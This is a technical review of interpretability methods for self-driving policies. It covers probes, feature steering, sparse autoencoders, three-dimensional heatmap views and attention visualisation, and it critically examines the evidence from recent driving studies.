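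The probes predicted which cell a vehicle would occupy in one, two, three and four seconds, using an 8 by 8 grid around the ego vehicle with cells 12.5 metres wide. For the imitation policy, their F1 score, averaged so that every cell counts equally, stayed below 10% for other vehicles, compared with more than 50% for the ego vehicle's own future position.

These two figures aren't quite comparable, because at 10 metres per second the ego vehicle is at most a cell or so from the centre of the grid after one second, while other vehicles can be anywhere on it. The gain over a raw-input probe is a fairer measure. With the most training data, this gain at one second was 0.17 for the ego vehicle and 0.06 for other vehicles.

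The next table shows the gain for other vehicles and the share of drives in which the policy hit another vehicle in GPUDrive, the log-replay simulator. The collision rates are averages over three training runs, while the probes used the best run.

| Policy | Training scenes | Collisions with vehicles | Gain at 1 second | Gain at 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 18.3% | 0.020 | 0.012 |
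| Imitation | 10,000 | 7.3% | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| Imitation | 80,000 | 7.3% | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Reinforcement | 100 | 9.1% | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| Reinforcement | 1,000 | 6.0% | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Reinforcement | 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.056 | −0.008 |

For the imitation policy, collisions and probe results both stopped improving at about 10,000 scenes. For the reinforcement policy, the collision rate fell by more than half between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, but the probe's gain at four seconds disappeared. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy increasingly concentrates on the near future and discards the rest. They also note that traffic driven by such policies is easier to predict from the raw input, which leaves less room for a gain. Under either explanation, the safest of these policies would rank last if they were ranked by how well they encode the distant future.

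More data also concentrated the imitation policy's gains on vehicles near the ego vehicle, which makes sense. But the gains were similar whether those nearby vehicles were approaching or moving away.

### An empty road and late warnings

Jeon and colleagues also removed vehicles at random from 10,000 test scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though they had no other vehicles to avoid. Training on more scenes reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers conclude that the policies partly depend on other vehicles in a spurious way. Other cars show where the road goes, so a policy could learn to follow them instead of the lane. But empty roads are rare in the training data, and the policies may just handle unusual inputs badly. Replacing the removed cars with parked ones well off the road would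 help to separate the two explanations.

To study crashes, the team compared the probability that the probe gave each grid cell shortly before a collision, w, with that cell's average over whole drives, a:

(w − a) / a

If the policy encoded an upcoming crash, this value should rise early in the cells near the ego vehicle. For the imitation policy, it stayed weak and scattered four, three and two seconds before the crash, and became clearly concentrated only in the last second. The reinforcement policy showed a similar pattern, though this result is based on far fewer crashes.

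Jeon and colleagues consider one second before the crash too late to avoid it, but whether it is depends on the car's speed. If the obstacle is stationary and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop from 10 metres per second in 8.3 metres, and it has 10 metres available. From 15 metres per second it needs 18.8 metres and has only 15.

The analysis also lacks a comparison with near misses. If the probe's signal rises just as late when the policy avoids the other car, late prediction can't explain why only some encounters end in crashes. An auditor could check this with encounters that started at the same distance and closing speed as the crashes but ended safely.

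### Correcting a prediction

The most interesting experiment in the study changes a prediction inside the network. The researchers chose the cell where they wanted the network to expect another vehicle, and added the probe's direction for that cell to the vehicle's activations g in an early layer:

g′ = g + (α / 4) × Σ over the four time horizons of w_s

Here α sets the strength of the change. They then used a second probe to read the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer. In some scenes they moved the other vehicle's predicted path onto the ego vehicle's, to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one, to see whether the plan would improve.

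| Policy | Plan adapted to a conflict | Plan recovered after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

Altogether, the plan changed as intended in 113 of 181 cases, or 62%. This is good evidence that predictions about other vehicles at least sometimes influence the plan. It's weaker evidence that wrong predictions cause bad plans, because corrections helped in only 20 of 34 cases. The reinforcement policy's perfect result comes from five cases and is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 48% to 100%.

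The imitation policy changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15. Some of the failures to speed up may come from the grid, because speeding up from 10 to 12 metres per second moves the car's position after four seconds by 8 metres, and the new position may still be in the same cell.

Jeon and colleagues show a few examples with a random cell in place of the correct one. In some the plan stayed the same, and in one it turned into a zigzag. A count of how often random changes alter the plan would make the 62% much easier to judge. The team also did not let the altered policies drive, so the only evidence that the plans are safer is the second probe's output.

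### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only what the auditor thought to look for. Looking at single activations doesn't help much either, because one number in a layer often responds to several unrelated things, for example to brake lights and to left turns. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It involves five steps:

1. **Activation.** Record the activation vector x of one layer in many scenes.
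2. **Sparse code.** An encoder turns x into a code z with one number per feature. It keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.
3. **Reconstruction.** A decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², the squared difference between the two.
4. **Naming.** For each feature, look at the scenes where it is strongest and work out what they have in common.
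5. **Change.** Set a feature to zero or increase it, decode the new code, and run the rest of the policy.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a training loss that includes a penalty on the code, scaled by a factor λ, as an alternative to keeping a fixed number of features.

A layer with two activations illustrates why this works. Suppose it stores three features as directions: "car ahead" as (1, 0), "red light" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "left turn" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first activation responds to all three, so it has no single meaning. If a scene produces x = (−1, 1.74), the dot product of x with each direction is about −1 for "car ahead", 2 for "red light" and −1 for "left turn". With k = 1, the code keeps only "red light", and 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) rebuilds x exactly.

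The example needs three features for two activations, and in general the code should be longer than the activation vector. In recent driving studies, the autoencoders' codes are not. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, use 384 features for a layer with 384 activations. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, chose 256 features, which they also give as an ideal size for the layer itself. They preferred 256 to 1,024 because larger codes spread the car's speed and acceleration over many features and risked memorising individual drives. But if the network stores more features than the code has, some will still be mixed together.

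### Giving the features names

Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS and iPad, two planners that score many candidate paths and drive the highest-scoring one. They put an autoencoder just before the scoring step, grouped features that tended to be active together, and looked at the scenes where each group was most active. One group was active at intersections, another on straight roads, and another when the ego vehicle was following other traffic.

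A feature can be active without favouring the chosen path. In one scene, feature 162, which responds to yellow markings at left turns, was highly active but counted against the selected path, which went straight on. The researchers found this by relevance propagation from the path's score back to the autoencoder. They also traced single features back to the camera image to produce heatmaps. These should be read with caution, because a feature may represent the lighting or the weather and have no particular place in the image. In GTRS, the image network also tended to brighten the centre of the heatmap whatever the feature.

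Gagvani and colleagues automated more of the process. Their planner ranks 50 candidate paths using one front camera, the car's last four seconds of motion and the route intent (straight, left or right). It learned from 250,000 samples of recorded Waymo driving. They linked features that were often active in the same scenes and got four groups. Each scene's most active group identified the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, although the grouping didn't use the intent labels.

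This figure is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons:

- The route intent is one of the planner's inputs, so the planner didn't have to infer it. The result confirms that the autoencoder can find something known to be there, which is a useful check on the method.
- Most scenes are straight. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. For these to average 98.3%, between 78% and 89% of scenes must be straight, so always answering "straight" would also score that much.

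The two "straight" groups also separated slow scenes from fast ones, though speed was in the input as well.

Naming a feature after the scenes that activate it most strongly can also be misleading. Gagvani and colleagues compared how each feature varied with the planned path in ordinary scenes to how the path changed when they increased the feature. For sideways displacement, the two were fairly closely related, with a correlation of 0.69 across features. For path curvature, the correlation was −0.29, and the direction agreed for only 40% of features. An auditor who named a feature "sharp bend" after its strongest scenes might well find that increasing it straightens the path.

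### Which inputs do the features depend on?

The next question is how much of the code depends on the camera image. Gagvani and colleagues took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three route intents and two histories, one of a stopped car and one of a car moving steadily at 6 metres per second. They then divided the variance in the features among the inputs:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
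| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The image is therefore involved in about a third of the variance. The combined share means that the same image has a different effect when the car is turning or already moving, as it should. The other two-thirds of the variance does not depend on the image, even though the policy steers by camera. This fits the copycat problem, in which a policy relies on its own past motion.

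These shares depend on the inputs chosen for the comparison as well as on the planner. If the second history had been of a car at 20 metres per second, past motion would probably have accounted for a larger share. An input that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large effect on safety. A pedestrian may affect only one feature in a few scenes, but that feature may be the one that makes the car stop.

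Motzkus and Bernhard got a simpler result by removing whole inputs from iPad. Removing the rear camera didn't change the features, and they found no measurable gradient from the output to that camera. An auditor can be much more confident in this finding than in the name of any single feature. Training may be the cause, since NAVSIM counts only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, so a policy gains little from tracking cars behind it. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other policies trained on NAVSIM have the same gap. Someone who saw a rear camera in the sensor list could easily assume that the policy uses it to check behind the car before changing lanes.

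### From features to scores

GTRS has a separate output head for each term of the driving score, such as collisions, progress and traffic lights. This makes it possible to draw a circuit, a map of which features influence which heads. Motzkus and Bernhard first made a quick estimate of the influence of feature i on head f:

(∂f / ∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − average zᵢ)

They then set each of the most promising features to its average value and measured how much the head's output changed. The finished circuit includes only links stronger than a chosen fraction of the strongest link to the same head.

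They did this for the group of features that respond to a car ahead. These features influenced every head, including some that have little to do with collisions. Feature 58, for example, influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that a car close in front often means a queue at a junction, so the network learned to associate close cars with traffic lights. They consider this a spurious correlation, since the rule concerns the light and not the car.

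That seems right, but the circuit doesn't show how much harm the shortcut does. Because the threshold is relative, a head can have visible links even if every feature's influence on it is tiny. The planner's traffic-light score was also already 0.999, which left almost no room for visible errors. An auditor could settle the matter by testing the planner with a stopped car on a road without lights, then with an empty lane in front of a red light, and checking whether it chooses the right path in each case.

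Reassuringly, the "car ahead" features had a much stronger influence on the two collision heads for paths that would hit the car ahead.

Heads that score compliance are harder to explain. The traffic-light head, for example, gives its highest score when there is no light in the scene, so its highest-scoring examples show nothing of interest. An auditor should start with the lowest-scoring paths instead. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners predict violations directly, which would make their heads easier to explain.

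### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also used the circuits to change how GTRS drives. They picked feature 177, which lowered several scores at once, and features 59 and 71, which were closely related to it. Then they set all three to zero in every scene:

| NAVSIM measure | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS, the overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays on drivable ground | 0.746 | 0.875 |
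| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

GTRS scored 0.524 without the autoencoder. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score by 0.028, although it reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the activations. The fair figure for the improvement is therefore 0.069.

The planner became more cautious, giving up progress to stay on the road, and the benchmark rewards this. A loss of 0.1 in progress lowers the overall score by at most 0.03, but a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero. Almost any change that made GTRS prefer slower paths might therefore have raised its score. Testing whether these three features were special would have required removing other sets of three, or simply penalising long paths.

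The choice of autoencoder alone also changed the score by 0.134, more than the gain from removing the three features. GTRS scored 0.418 with 128 features and 0.552 with 1,024 features, 128 of them active at a time. The second score is higher than the original planner's, even with no features removed.

Motzkus and Bernhard don't report testing the removal on different scenes from the ones they used to choose the features. If they used the same scenes, the gain is probably overstated, because some of the 256 features will look harmful by chance. They also refer to improved closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM isn't a full closed loop. A car that is slower to pull out could cause new problems later, and the test wouldn't show them.

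Nor do they say what the three features represent. The result is a promising repair, but it doesn't yet explain what was wrong.

### Edited images and steered features

Gagvani and colleagues tested their features with edited photographs. They used an object detector and a vision-language model to propose a change that suited each scene, and an image generator to make it. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. The edits turned a green light red in 193 images, added a pedestrian in 145 and added a stop sign in 46. The planner received the same past motion and route intent as it had with the original image, so only the image differed.

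In one example, turning the light red strongly changed a few features and switched the path from straight ahead to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. In one failed edit, however, the generator put a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the scene and deleted several parked cars. It would have been hard to tell which of these changes affected the features. CARLA avoids this problem because an auditor can change only the light.

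Next, they increased one feature at a time and measured the change in braking. Some features controlled braking very well. Increasing feature 137 raised braking by 0.72 standard deviations on average, and raised it in every scene tested. But this was the best braking feature out of 340, and they tested it in the scenes where it was already most active.

The general pattern was much weaker. If a feature becomes stronger when a light turns red, increasing it by hand should make the planner brake. The direction agreed in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.17, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Gagvani and colleagues present the agreement as consistently positive but acknowledge that some features respond to the image without clearly affecting braking. An auditor therefore can't assume that a "red light" feature makes the car stop, even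 if it responds reliably to red lights.

Finally, they used the features to improve the planner's choice among its 50 paths. They froze the planner and trained a small network to predict the errors in its path scores from the features. This reduced the average displacement error of the chosen path by 3.44%. The reduction was 2.74% when the network received the raw activations instead, and 2.86% when it used an encoder trained from scratch on the task.

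Most of the gain therefore came from the extra network. The planner's original error was 1.40 metres, so the full correction reduces it by about 5 centimetres, which is about 1 centimetre more than with raw activations in place of the autoencoder. The researchers used the same data to decide when to stop training and to compute the final scores, which makes such a small difference hard to trust.

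They argue that the features carry useful information beyond the raw activations. This can't be literally true, because the encoder computes the features from those activations and can only rearrange the information or lose some of it. Their other explanation, that the autoencoder makes the information easier for a small network to use, is more plausible.

The evaluation was entirely open-loop, so it doesn't show whether a planner with a stronger braking feature would stop smoothly or brake repeatedly as its own speed changed. An auditor could find out by increasing feature 137 during two drives in CARLA, one with a pedestrian on the road and one without. If the car braked equally hard in both, the feature would encode a general command to brake rather than a response to pedestrians.

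## How are three-dimensional views of a policy's perception built?

A three-dimensional view places the heatmap scores in space, together with the surrounding objects and the policy's planned path, so an auditor can check whether a bright spot is near that path. A heatmap on a camera image doesn't show distance, so the same bright spot could be a pedestrian at 20 metres or a wall at 60. Some policies already work with positions in metres, which makes the view easy to draw. For the rest, the auditor has to supply the distances.

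### The layers and where they come from

| Layer | Usual source | Connection to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| True boxes | simulator records | none, unless the policy takes a list of objects |
| Detected boxes | separate detector, or the policy's own detection head | only the head uses the policy's features |
| Lidar points | the policy's lidar, or one the auditor added | an input only in the first case |
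| Surfaces | depth camera or reconstructed scene | none |
| Importance scores | a heatmap method | computed from the policy |
| Candidate and chosen paths | the policy | its output |

Ground-truth boxes can easily mislead, because they come from the simulator and would look the same if the policy's camera were covered. An inspector who sees a crisp box around a cyclist and a path that curves past it may assume the policy detected the cyclist when it did not. It helps to draw the true boxes as thin outlines and the policy's own detections as solid boxes, and to let the inspector switch the true ones off. In *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving*, Que, Zhu and colleagues (2026) mark the lidar points and vehicles in their figures as "context only" because their planner drives from camera images and the car's own state.

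All layers need the same coordinate frame and the same clock. Suppose a policy plans twice a second while the car travels at 10 metres per second. Just before each new plan, the car has moved 5 metres since the last one. A viewer that redraws the old path from the car's current position shifts it 5 metres forward, perhaps into a stopped car that the real plan avoided. Saving each plan with the car's position and heading at that moment prevents this. CARLA's Y axis points right, but many robotics tools expect it to point left, so importing data without flipping the Y axis moves a pedestrian to the wrong side of the road.

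The drawn path may also differ from the path the car takes. In Que and colleagues' illustrations of collisions, the outlines of the cars follow the planned paths exactly, without the simulator's controller. An auditor investigating a collision should draw the driven path as well.

### From a pixel to a point in space

Lifting a heatmap pixel into space reverses the projection from space to image. For a pixel in column u and row v, with depth d along the camera's axis, the position relative to the camera is:

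X = d

Y = d × (u − w/2) / f

Z = d × (h/2 − v) / f

As before, X points ahead, Y to the right and Z up, f is the focal length, and the image is w pixels wide and h pixels high. The camera's pose, its rotation R and position t, then gives the point's position in the world:

p = R (X, Y, Z) + t

With a focal length of 400 pixels and the image centre at column 400, a pixel in column 440 lies 20 × 40/400 = 2 metres to the right if its depth is 20 metres, and 6 metres to the right if its depth is 60 metres. The heatmap supplies only the column, the row and the score, so for a given pixel, the point's position depends entirely on the depth.

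Heatmaps are usually blurry, so heat at the edge of an object can spill onto the background. The pedestrian 20 metres away covers columns 434 to 446 and rows 304 to 340, and a wall stands 60 metres from the camera. If the heat spills over by 10 pixels on each side, the extra pixels get the depth of whatever is visible there. Next to the pedestrian's head and shoulders, that is the wall, so two hot strips appear on it, each 1.5 metres wide, starting 3.6 and 6.9 metres to the right. Lower down, the background is the road, so the spill forms streaks on the asphalt between the pedestrian and the wall.

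The error looks larger in the three-dimensional view than in the image. The pedestrian's 432 pixels cover about 1.1 square metres. The spill on the wall comes from fewer than half as many pixels but covers 4.2 square metres, because the wall is three times as far away and each pixel there spans three times the width and height. A viewer might reasonably conclude that the policy responds mainly to the wall.

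Object masks can prevent some of this. *Vision-based Lifting of 2D Object Detections for Automated Driving* (2025) segments the object inside each detected box before converting the box to three dimensions. An auditor can likewise use CARLA's instance masks to separate heat on the pedestrian from heat around the edge, and draw the two in different colours. Moving the edge heat onto the pedestrian would be a mistake, since the kerb beside them may have influenced the policy.

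For a coarse heatmap, it's better to draw each cell as a wedge that widens with distance. One cell of an 8 by 8 Grad-CAM map is 100 pixels wide, which spans 5 metres at a depth of 20 metres and 15 metres at a depth of 60. The wedge shows that the method can't locate the important object more precisely than the width of a cell.

### Wrong depths and hidden surfaces

CARLA's depth camera gives the simulator's exact depths, which can differ from the policy's own estimates. Suppose a policy brakes too late because its features encode a pedestrian's distance as 30 metres instead of 20. Heat lifted into 3D with the camera's depths still appears on the pedestrian at 20 metres, so the error isn't visible. To show it, the auditor needs to decode the policy's distance estimate, for example with a linear probe, and draw it as a second marker.

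Real recordings have no exact depth image, so a network often has to estimate the depth. An error of 10% at 60 metres moves a point 6 metres along its ray, which in column 440 shifts it 0.6 metres sideways. Where a near object meets a far background, the network may also blend the two depths. A pixel at the pedestrian's edge could then get a depth of 40 metres, which would put its heat in empty space. Lidar depths are more accurate but have gaps, especially on small, distant objects.

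Lifting assigns heat only to surfaces the camera can see. If a policy slows down because a child's feet are visible under a parked van, the feet and perhaps the van receive heat, while the rest of the child, the far side of the van and the road behind it stay dark. An inspector who rotates the view may mistake those dark areas for things the policy ignored, so the viewer should show unobserved surfaces in a separate colour, such as grey.

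A three-dimensional view can leave out all the heat on the sky. CARLA's depth image ends at 1,000 metres, and a view limited to the nearest 100 metres cuts off everything beyond that. A policy that relied heavily on the sky would then appear to concentrate on the road. Printing the share of heat outside the view lets readers see how much is missing.

### Adding up the heat

One frame gives a cloud of coloured points. To combine several cameras or frames, the auditor divides space into voxels (small cubes) and collects the scores that land in each. For voxel g, which contains n points with scores hᵢ, the average is:

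H(g) = (1/n) × Σ hᵢ

Adding the scores without dividing by n favours nearby surfaces. A square metre facing the camera covers 400 pixels at 20 metres but 44 at 60 metres, so with equal scores per pixel the nearer surface's total would be about nine times as high. Dividing by n corrects this, but then one stray pixel can make a whole voxel bright. It therefore helps to keep n and fade voxels that contain few points.

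Even a correct average can be hard to interpret. *Detectable by Design* (2026), which projects the responses of image detectors onto three-dimensional shapes, notes that earlier work usually left implicit what the combined response means geometrically. With driving heatmaps, the auditor should at least avoid averaging braking scores with steering scores, or averaging maps that were scaled separately for each frame.

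Moving objects leave trails in the accumulated heat. A cyclist who rides at 5 metres per second and stays bright for two seconds leaves a streak 10 metres long. To avoid this, the auditor can use the simulator's records to attach the heat to the cyclist's box, so that it moves with the cyclist, and accumulate heat in world coordinates only for stationary surfaces.

A bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from above in metres around the ego vehicle, needs much less memory than a voxel grid. At a resolution of 20 centimetres, an area of 80 by 80 metres has 160,000 cells, while adding 8 metres of height makes 6.4 million voxels. But the flat map merges everything in a vertical column, so heat on an overhead traffic light looks like heat on the road beneath it.

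### Policies that already use a map

A policy whose input is a map needs no lifting. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such an input, a stack of images with a fixed number of metres per pixel. Separate images show the route, the drivable area, the lane boundaries and the traffic lights at several moments.

Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, used this kind of map for an early attempt at readable attention. They started from ChauffeurNet, a Waymo network that receives the road layout, the traffic lights and the detected road users as images from above, and predicts the car's path. Adding an ordinary attention layer made the paths less accurate, and its maps highlighted almost everything that could matter. Kim and Bansal therefore forced the attended information through a bottleneck:

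1. The network gives each cell an attention weight and multiplies the cell's features by it.
2. It attaches a code for the cell's position.
3. It combines all cells into a single vector, which leaves little room for irrelevant detail.
4. The path generator receives this vector, plus the lane layout and similar background through a separate route.

To measure how concentrated a map was, they used its entropy:

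S = − Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ

The map has 50 by 50 cells. Its entropy would be 7.8 if all 2,500 cells had equal weights, and 1.4 if four cells shared all the weight equally. The bottleneck produced much sparser maps than ordinary attention and slightly more accurate paths than the original ChauffeurNet.

Kim and Bansal also changed the scenes. When they removed the vehicles ahead, the attention moved to a stop sign, and when they changed a red light to green, it moved to the vehicles ahead. These few examples show that the map changes sensibly with the scene, but they don't show how attention affects the path. In the failures Kim and Bansal report, the map showed too little attention to oncoming lanes at intersections. They couldn't tell whether the policy hadn't used those lanes or the map had failed to show that it did.

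Dark areas are harder to interpret because the lane layout takes a separate route, so a lane can influence the path without lighting up. As with Grad-CAM, enlarging the map makes it look more precise than it is, since each attention cell is 1.6 metres wide. The features in a cell also contain information from its surroundings. One version of the network often highlighted the gaps between objects. Adding the position codes improved the alignment but made the paths slightly less accurate.

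### From map cells back to the cameras

Many camera policies build a bird's-eye view internally. *BEV-VAE* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The first estimates a depth for each image feature and lifts the feature into space, much as an auditor lifts heat. The second starts from the map. Each cell sends a query to the camera images and samples their features around the places where the cell would appear:

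output = Σ over heads m of Wₘ × Σₖ Aₘₖ Vₘₖ

Here Vₘₖ is the image feature at sampling point k, Aₘₖ is its attention weight and Wₘ is a learned matrix. An auditor can draw lines from a cell to its sampling points, with each line's thickness proportional to its weight. If a cell has a weight of 0.3 in the planner's attention, and a point on a pedestrian has a weight of 0.5 in the cell's attention, the product is 0.15. These products link the plan to points in the image but, like any attention map, don't account for how large the features are or how the matrices change them.

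The sampling can put one object in two places. The pedestrian's head is 20 metres away and 1.8 metres above the road. A point 60 metres away, 6 metres to the right and 1.4 metres above the road falls on the same pixel, so both map cells can receive the same feature. *DFA3D* (2023) attributes this ambiguity to the lack of depth in two-dimensional attention. It reduces the ambiguity by using estimated depth to sample in three dimensions. In a view of the policy's features, a faint second pedestrian on the same ray is therefore more likely to be an artefact than a detection.

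The planner may not use the whole map. According to *BEVCast* (2026), a policy called SSR compresses its map into 16 vectors that depend on the navigation command, so a display of the full map can show details that never reach the planner. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) blocks its planner from attending to certain cells. This improved closed-loop driving even when the block was applied only during testing, so some of that attention had apparently been making the driving worse. An auditor can similarly block the cells around a bright object and check whether the path changes.

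### Planners that use tokens instead of a map

Recent planners often work without a map. The planner in *Driving on Registers* summarises four camera images in 64 tokens, 16 per camera. Each token is a list of numbers with no position in metres, but an auditor can see which image patches the token attends to and use their depth to place them in three dimensions.

Different front-camera tokens attend to the car ahead, the traffic lights and the edges of the road, while most rear-camera tokens contain nearly the same information. The part of the network that generates paths attends mainly to the front camera, even for left turns. The part that scores the paths also uses the left or rear camera, depending on how sharp the turn is and whether a collision threatens. A combined heatmap would hide this difference, so the view needs separate layers for generating and scoring paths.

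*SparseWAM* (2026) averages the attention over all its tokens and heads, enlarges the result to the size of the image and makes the weakest areas transparent. Its four examples highlight traffic lights, vehicles and road markings, but not billboards or walls. Averaging over tokens, like averaging over heads, can hide the attention of a token that specialises in distant cyclists.

At selected layers, the network in *ConDenseDrive* (2026) keeps the image tokens with the highest attention scores and merges all the others into one. A viewer could mark the merged patches in grey, because later layers receive them as a single token. Some of their information may remain in that token or in others that received it in earlier layers.

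Que and colleagues' planner has two sets of 16 queries, which need different drawings. Each query in the first set has an anchor, a point with coordinates in metres that the network can move. The network samples the images at eight points around the anchor at each of four heights, so an auditor can draw the anchor and its 32 samples directly in space. Training never required the anchors to match objects, so an anchor near a car isn't a detection. In the scene Que and colleagues illustrate, about a third of the attention goes to a "null" option with no position, and they report this share next to the picture.

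The second set attends to image cells. The network labels each cell with eight points along its line of sight, from 1 to 60 metres away, but the attention weight applies to the whole cell, so it should be drawn as a ray rather than a spot. In the eight examples that Que and colleagues inspected, this attention concentrated on a few cells of the rear camera. Those cells may contain useful information, or they may just receive leftover weight, because attention weights must sum to one.

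The final path is a weighted average of two plans, one from each set. On turns, the plan from the first set counts for 80%, and on straight roads each counts for half. A view of a left turn that showed both sets at equal brightness would therefore overstate the second set's influence on the path.

### Colouring the objects in a list

Attention is easiest to draw for policies that receive a list of objects, because each weight already belongs to a box. In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) added up the attention to each vehicle over all layers and heads, and drew a red rectangle around the vehicle with the highest total.

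To test these choices, they let a rule-based expert drive in CARLA while it could see only the vehicle PlanT highlighted. The expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.1% when it saw only the nearest vehicle. It kept 82.8% when it saw only the vehicle most important to another planner, which they identified by removing each vehicle in turn. In one failure, PlanT highlighted a car close behind and missed the relevant one. The results suggest that PlanT's attention usually picks the vehicle a careful driver needs to know about. However, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez point out, the test measures the expert's driving, not the vehicle's effect on PlanT's own plan.

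The colours also depend on how the software combines the weights. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried three methods on PlanT 2.0. Using only the last layer was the least accurate method at every threshold. Adding up all layers found more of the relevant objects, while attention rollout raised fewer false alarms. Their figures put dashed blue boxes around objects that changed the plan when removed and a green box around the object that attention selected, so disagreements are easy to spot.

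An object may be uncoloured because it was never in the policy's input list. By default, the original PlanT received only vehicles within 30 metres. The traffic light's state entered the network after the attention layers, so if the car stopped at a red light, the view would still put its red rectangle around some vehicle. *PlanT 2.0* added pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs, static objects and emergency vehicles to the input. A viewer that draws the simulator's true boxes should fade every object that was not in the policy's input.

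### Scenes decoded from the policy's features

A view can show a scene that a decoder produces from the policy's features, rather than showing attention. *Perception in Plan* (2025) uses ground truth to train two small decoders, one that turns these features into a map of the surroundings and another that produces boxes for other road users. An occupancy decoder is similar but gives each cell or voxel a probability of being occupied.

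*ME³-BEV* (2025) decodes a map from six camera images and compares it with CARLA's ground-truth overhead view. It concludes that the features are reliable because the road layout, lane markings and static obstacles match well. That is good evidence about roads but not much evidence about pedestrians. In an 80 by 80 metre map with 20-centimetre cells, a pedestrian fills about nine of 160,000 cells, so a decoder that missed the pedestrian could still be right in 99.99% of them. The auditor should count hits and misses separately for each type of object.

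A decoder may also draw what streets usually look like. If most roads in the training town continue behind parked vans, it can add the hidden stretch without evidence from the cameras. Testing in another town makes this easier to detect. Dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto (2025), in *An Initial Study of Bird's-Eye View Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained their decoder in one simulated town and tested it in a new one. The best version in the new town used four cameras. An auditor can also hatch the areas that no camera could see, so that viewers don't mistake a decoded road behind a van for one the cameras saw.

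Decoded scenes often look more certain than they are because the display turns probabilities into solid blocks. With a threshold of 0.5, a cell at 0.51 looks the same as one at 0.99. A threshold can also hide an object that the network predicts with certainty. If the network's output places a pedestrian in one of two neighbouring cells, with a probability of 0.5 for each, a threshold of 0.6 leaves both cells empty.

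Setting each cell's opacity to its predicted probability of being occupied is better if the probabilities are accurate. In a simulator, the auditor can check this by collecting, say, 1,000 cells with probabilities near 0.8 and counting how many are occupied. If only 600 are, the decoder is overconfident. Cells from the same object tend to be right or wrong together, so the sample should come from many scenes.

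### What the software offers

CARLA's recorder is a good starting point for viewing a whole drive. The replay script can follow a chosen vehicle, and a separate query finds vehicles that got stuck, based on a minimum distance and a time that the user can set. CARLA's *Extended documentation* still lists the recorder for the version built on Unreal Engine 5.

The entries listed in *Recorder Binary File Format* cover only simulator data, so the auditor has to save the policy's heatmaps, features and candidate paths separately, each with its frame number. Depth and instance cameras attached during a replay are useful for lifting old heatmaps into three dimensions. Changing the weather with the replay script in CARLA's *Retrieve simulation data* doesn't help with this, because each old heatmap belongs to the image the policy received during the original drive.

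NVIDIA's notebook for Alpamayo 1 draws the predicted path next to the human driver's path and prints the model's written reasoning. AlpaSim can save videos of its closed-loop runs, and NVIDIA's example command for Alpamayo 2 Super selects a layout called REASONING_OVERLAY. The simulator also computes measures such as progress, collisions and leaving the road, which NVIDIA suggests using with the videos to find failures for further training. These outputs help an auditor find the moment to inspect, but written reasoning shown over a video can't replace a visual layer computed from the network.

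Other viewers can fill some of the gaps. nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded drives, includes nuBoard, a viewer that replays scenarios from above. Rerun, a general open-source viewer, can show images, points, boxes and paths from any program on a common timeline. The auditor still has to supply correct camera poses and decide which layers count as the policy's own.

Neither Kim and Bansal nor Renz and colleagues tested whether inspectors find more faults with a three-dimensional view than with a heatmap on the camera image. A fair comparison would give two groups of inspectors the same scores and the same drives, including some in which the heat spills onto a wall, because the three-dimensional view could make that error more convincing.

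## Do these tools help people predict and judge a policy?

An inspector can find a heatmap or a three-dimensional view convincing and still misjudge the policy. To find out whether a display helps, researchers have to test whether people predict the car's actions and spot its faults better with the display than without it. Few studies of automated driving have done this. Some of the best evidence comes from CW-Net, a system by MIT and the self-driving company Motional that displays a planner's internal estimates as short phrases while the car drives.

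### What a user study should measure

A useful study tests at least one of four abilities:

| Ability | What participants do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | say what the car will do next, or when | the car does it |
| Fault detection | flag drives in which the policy is about to fail | flags on failing drives but not on sound ones |
| Diagnosis | name the cause of a failure | an intervention confirms the cause |
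| Justified trust | decide when to take over | takeovers where the policy would fail, and few elsewhere |

A prediction test needs clips in which the car does something surprising. If the car keeps going in 95% of the clips, a participant who always answers "keeps going" is right 95% of the time without understanding the policy.

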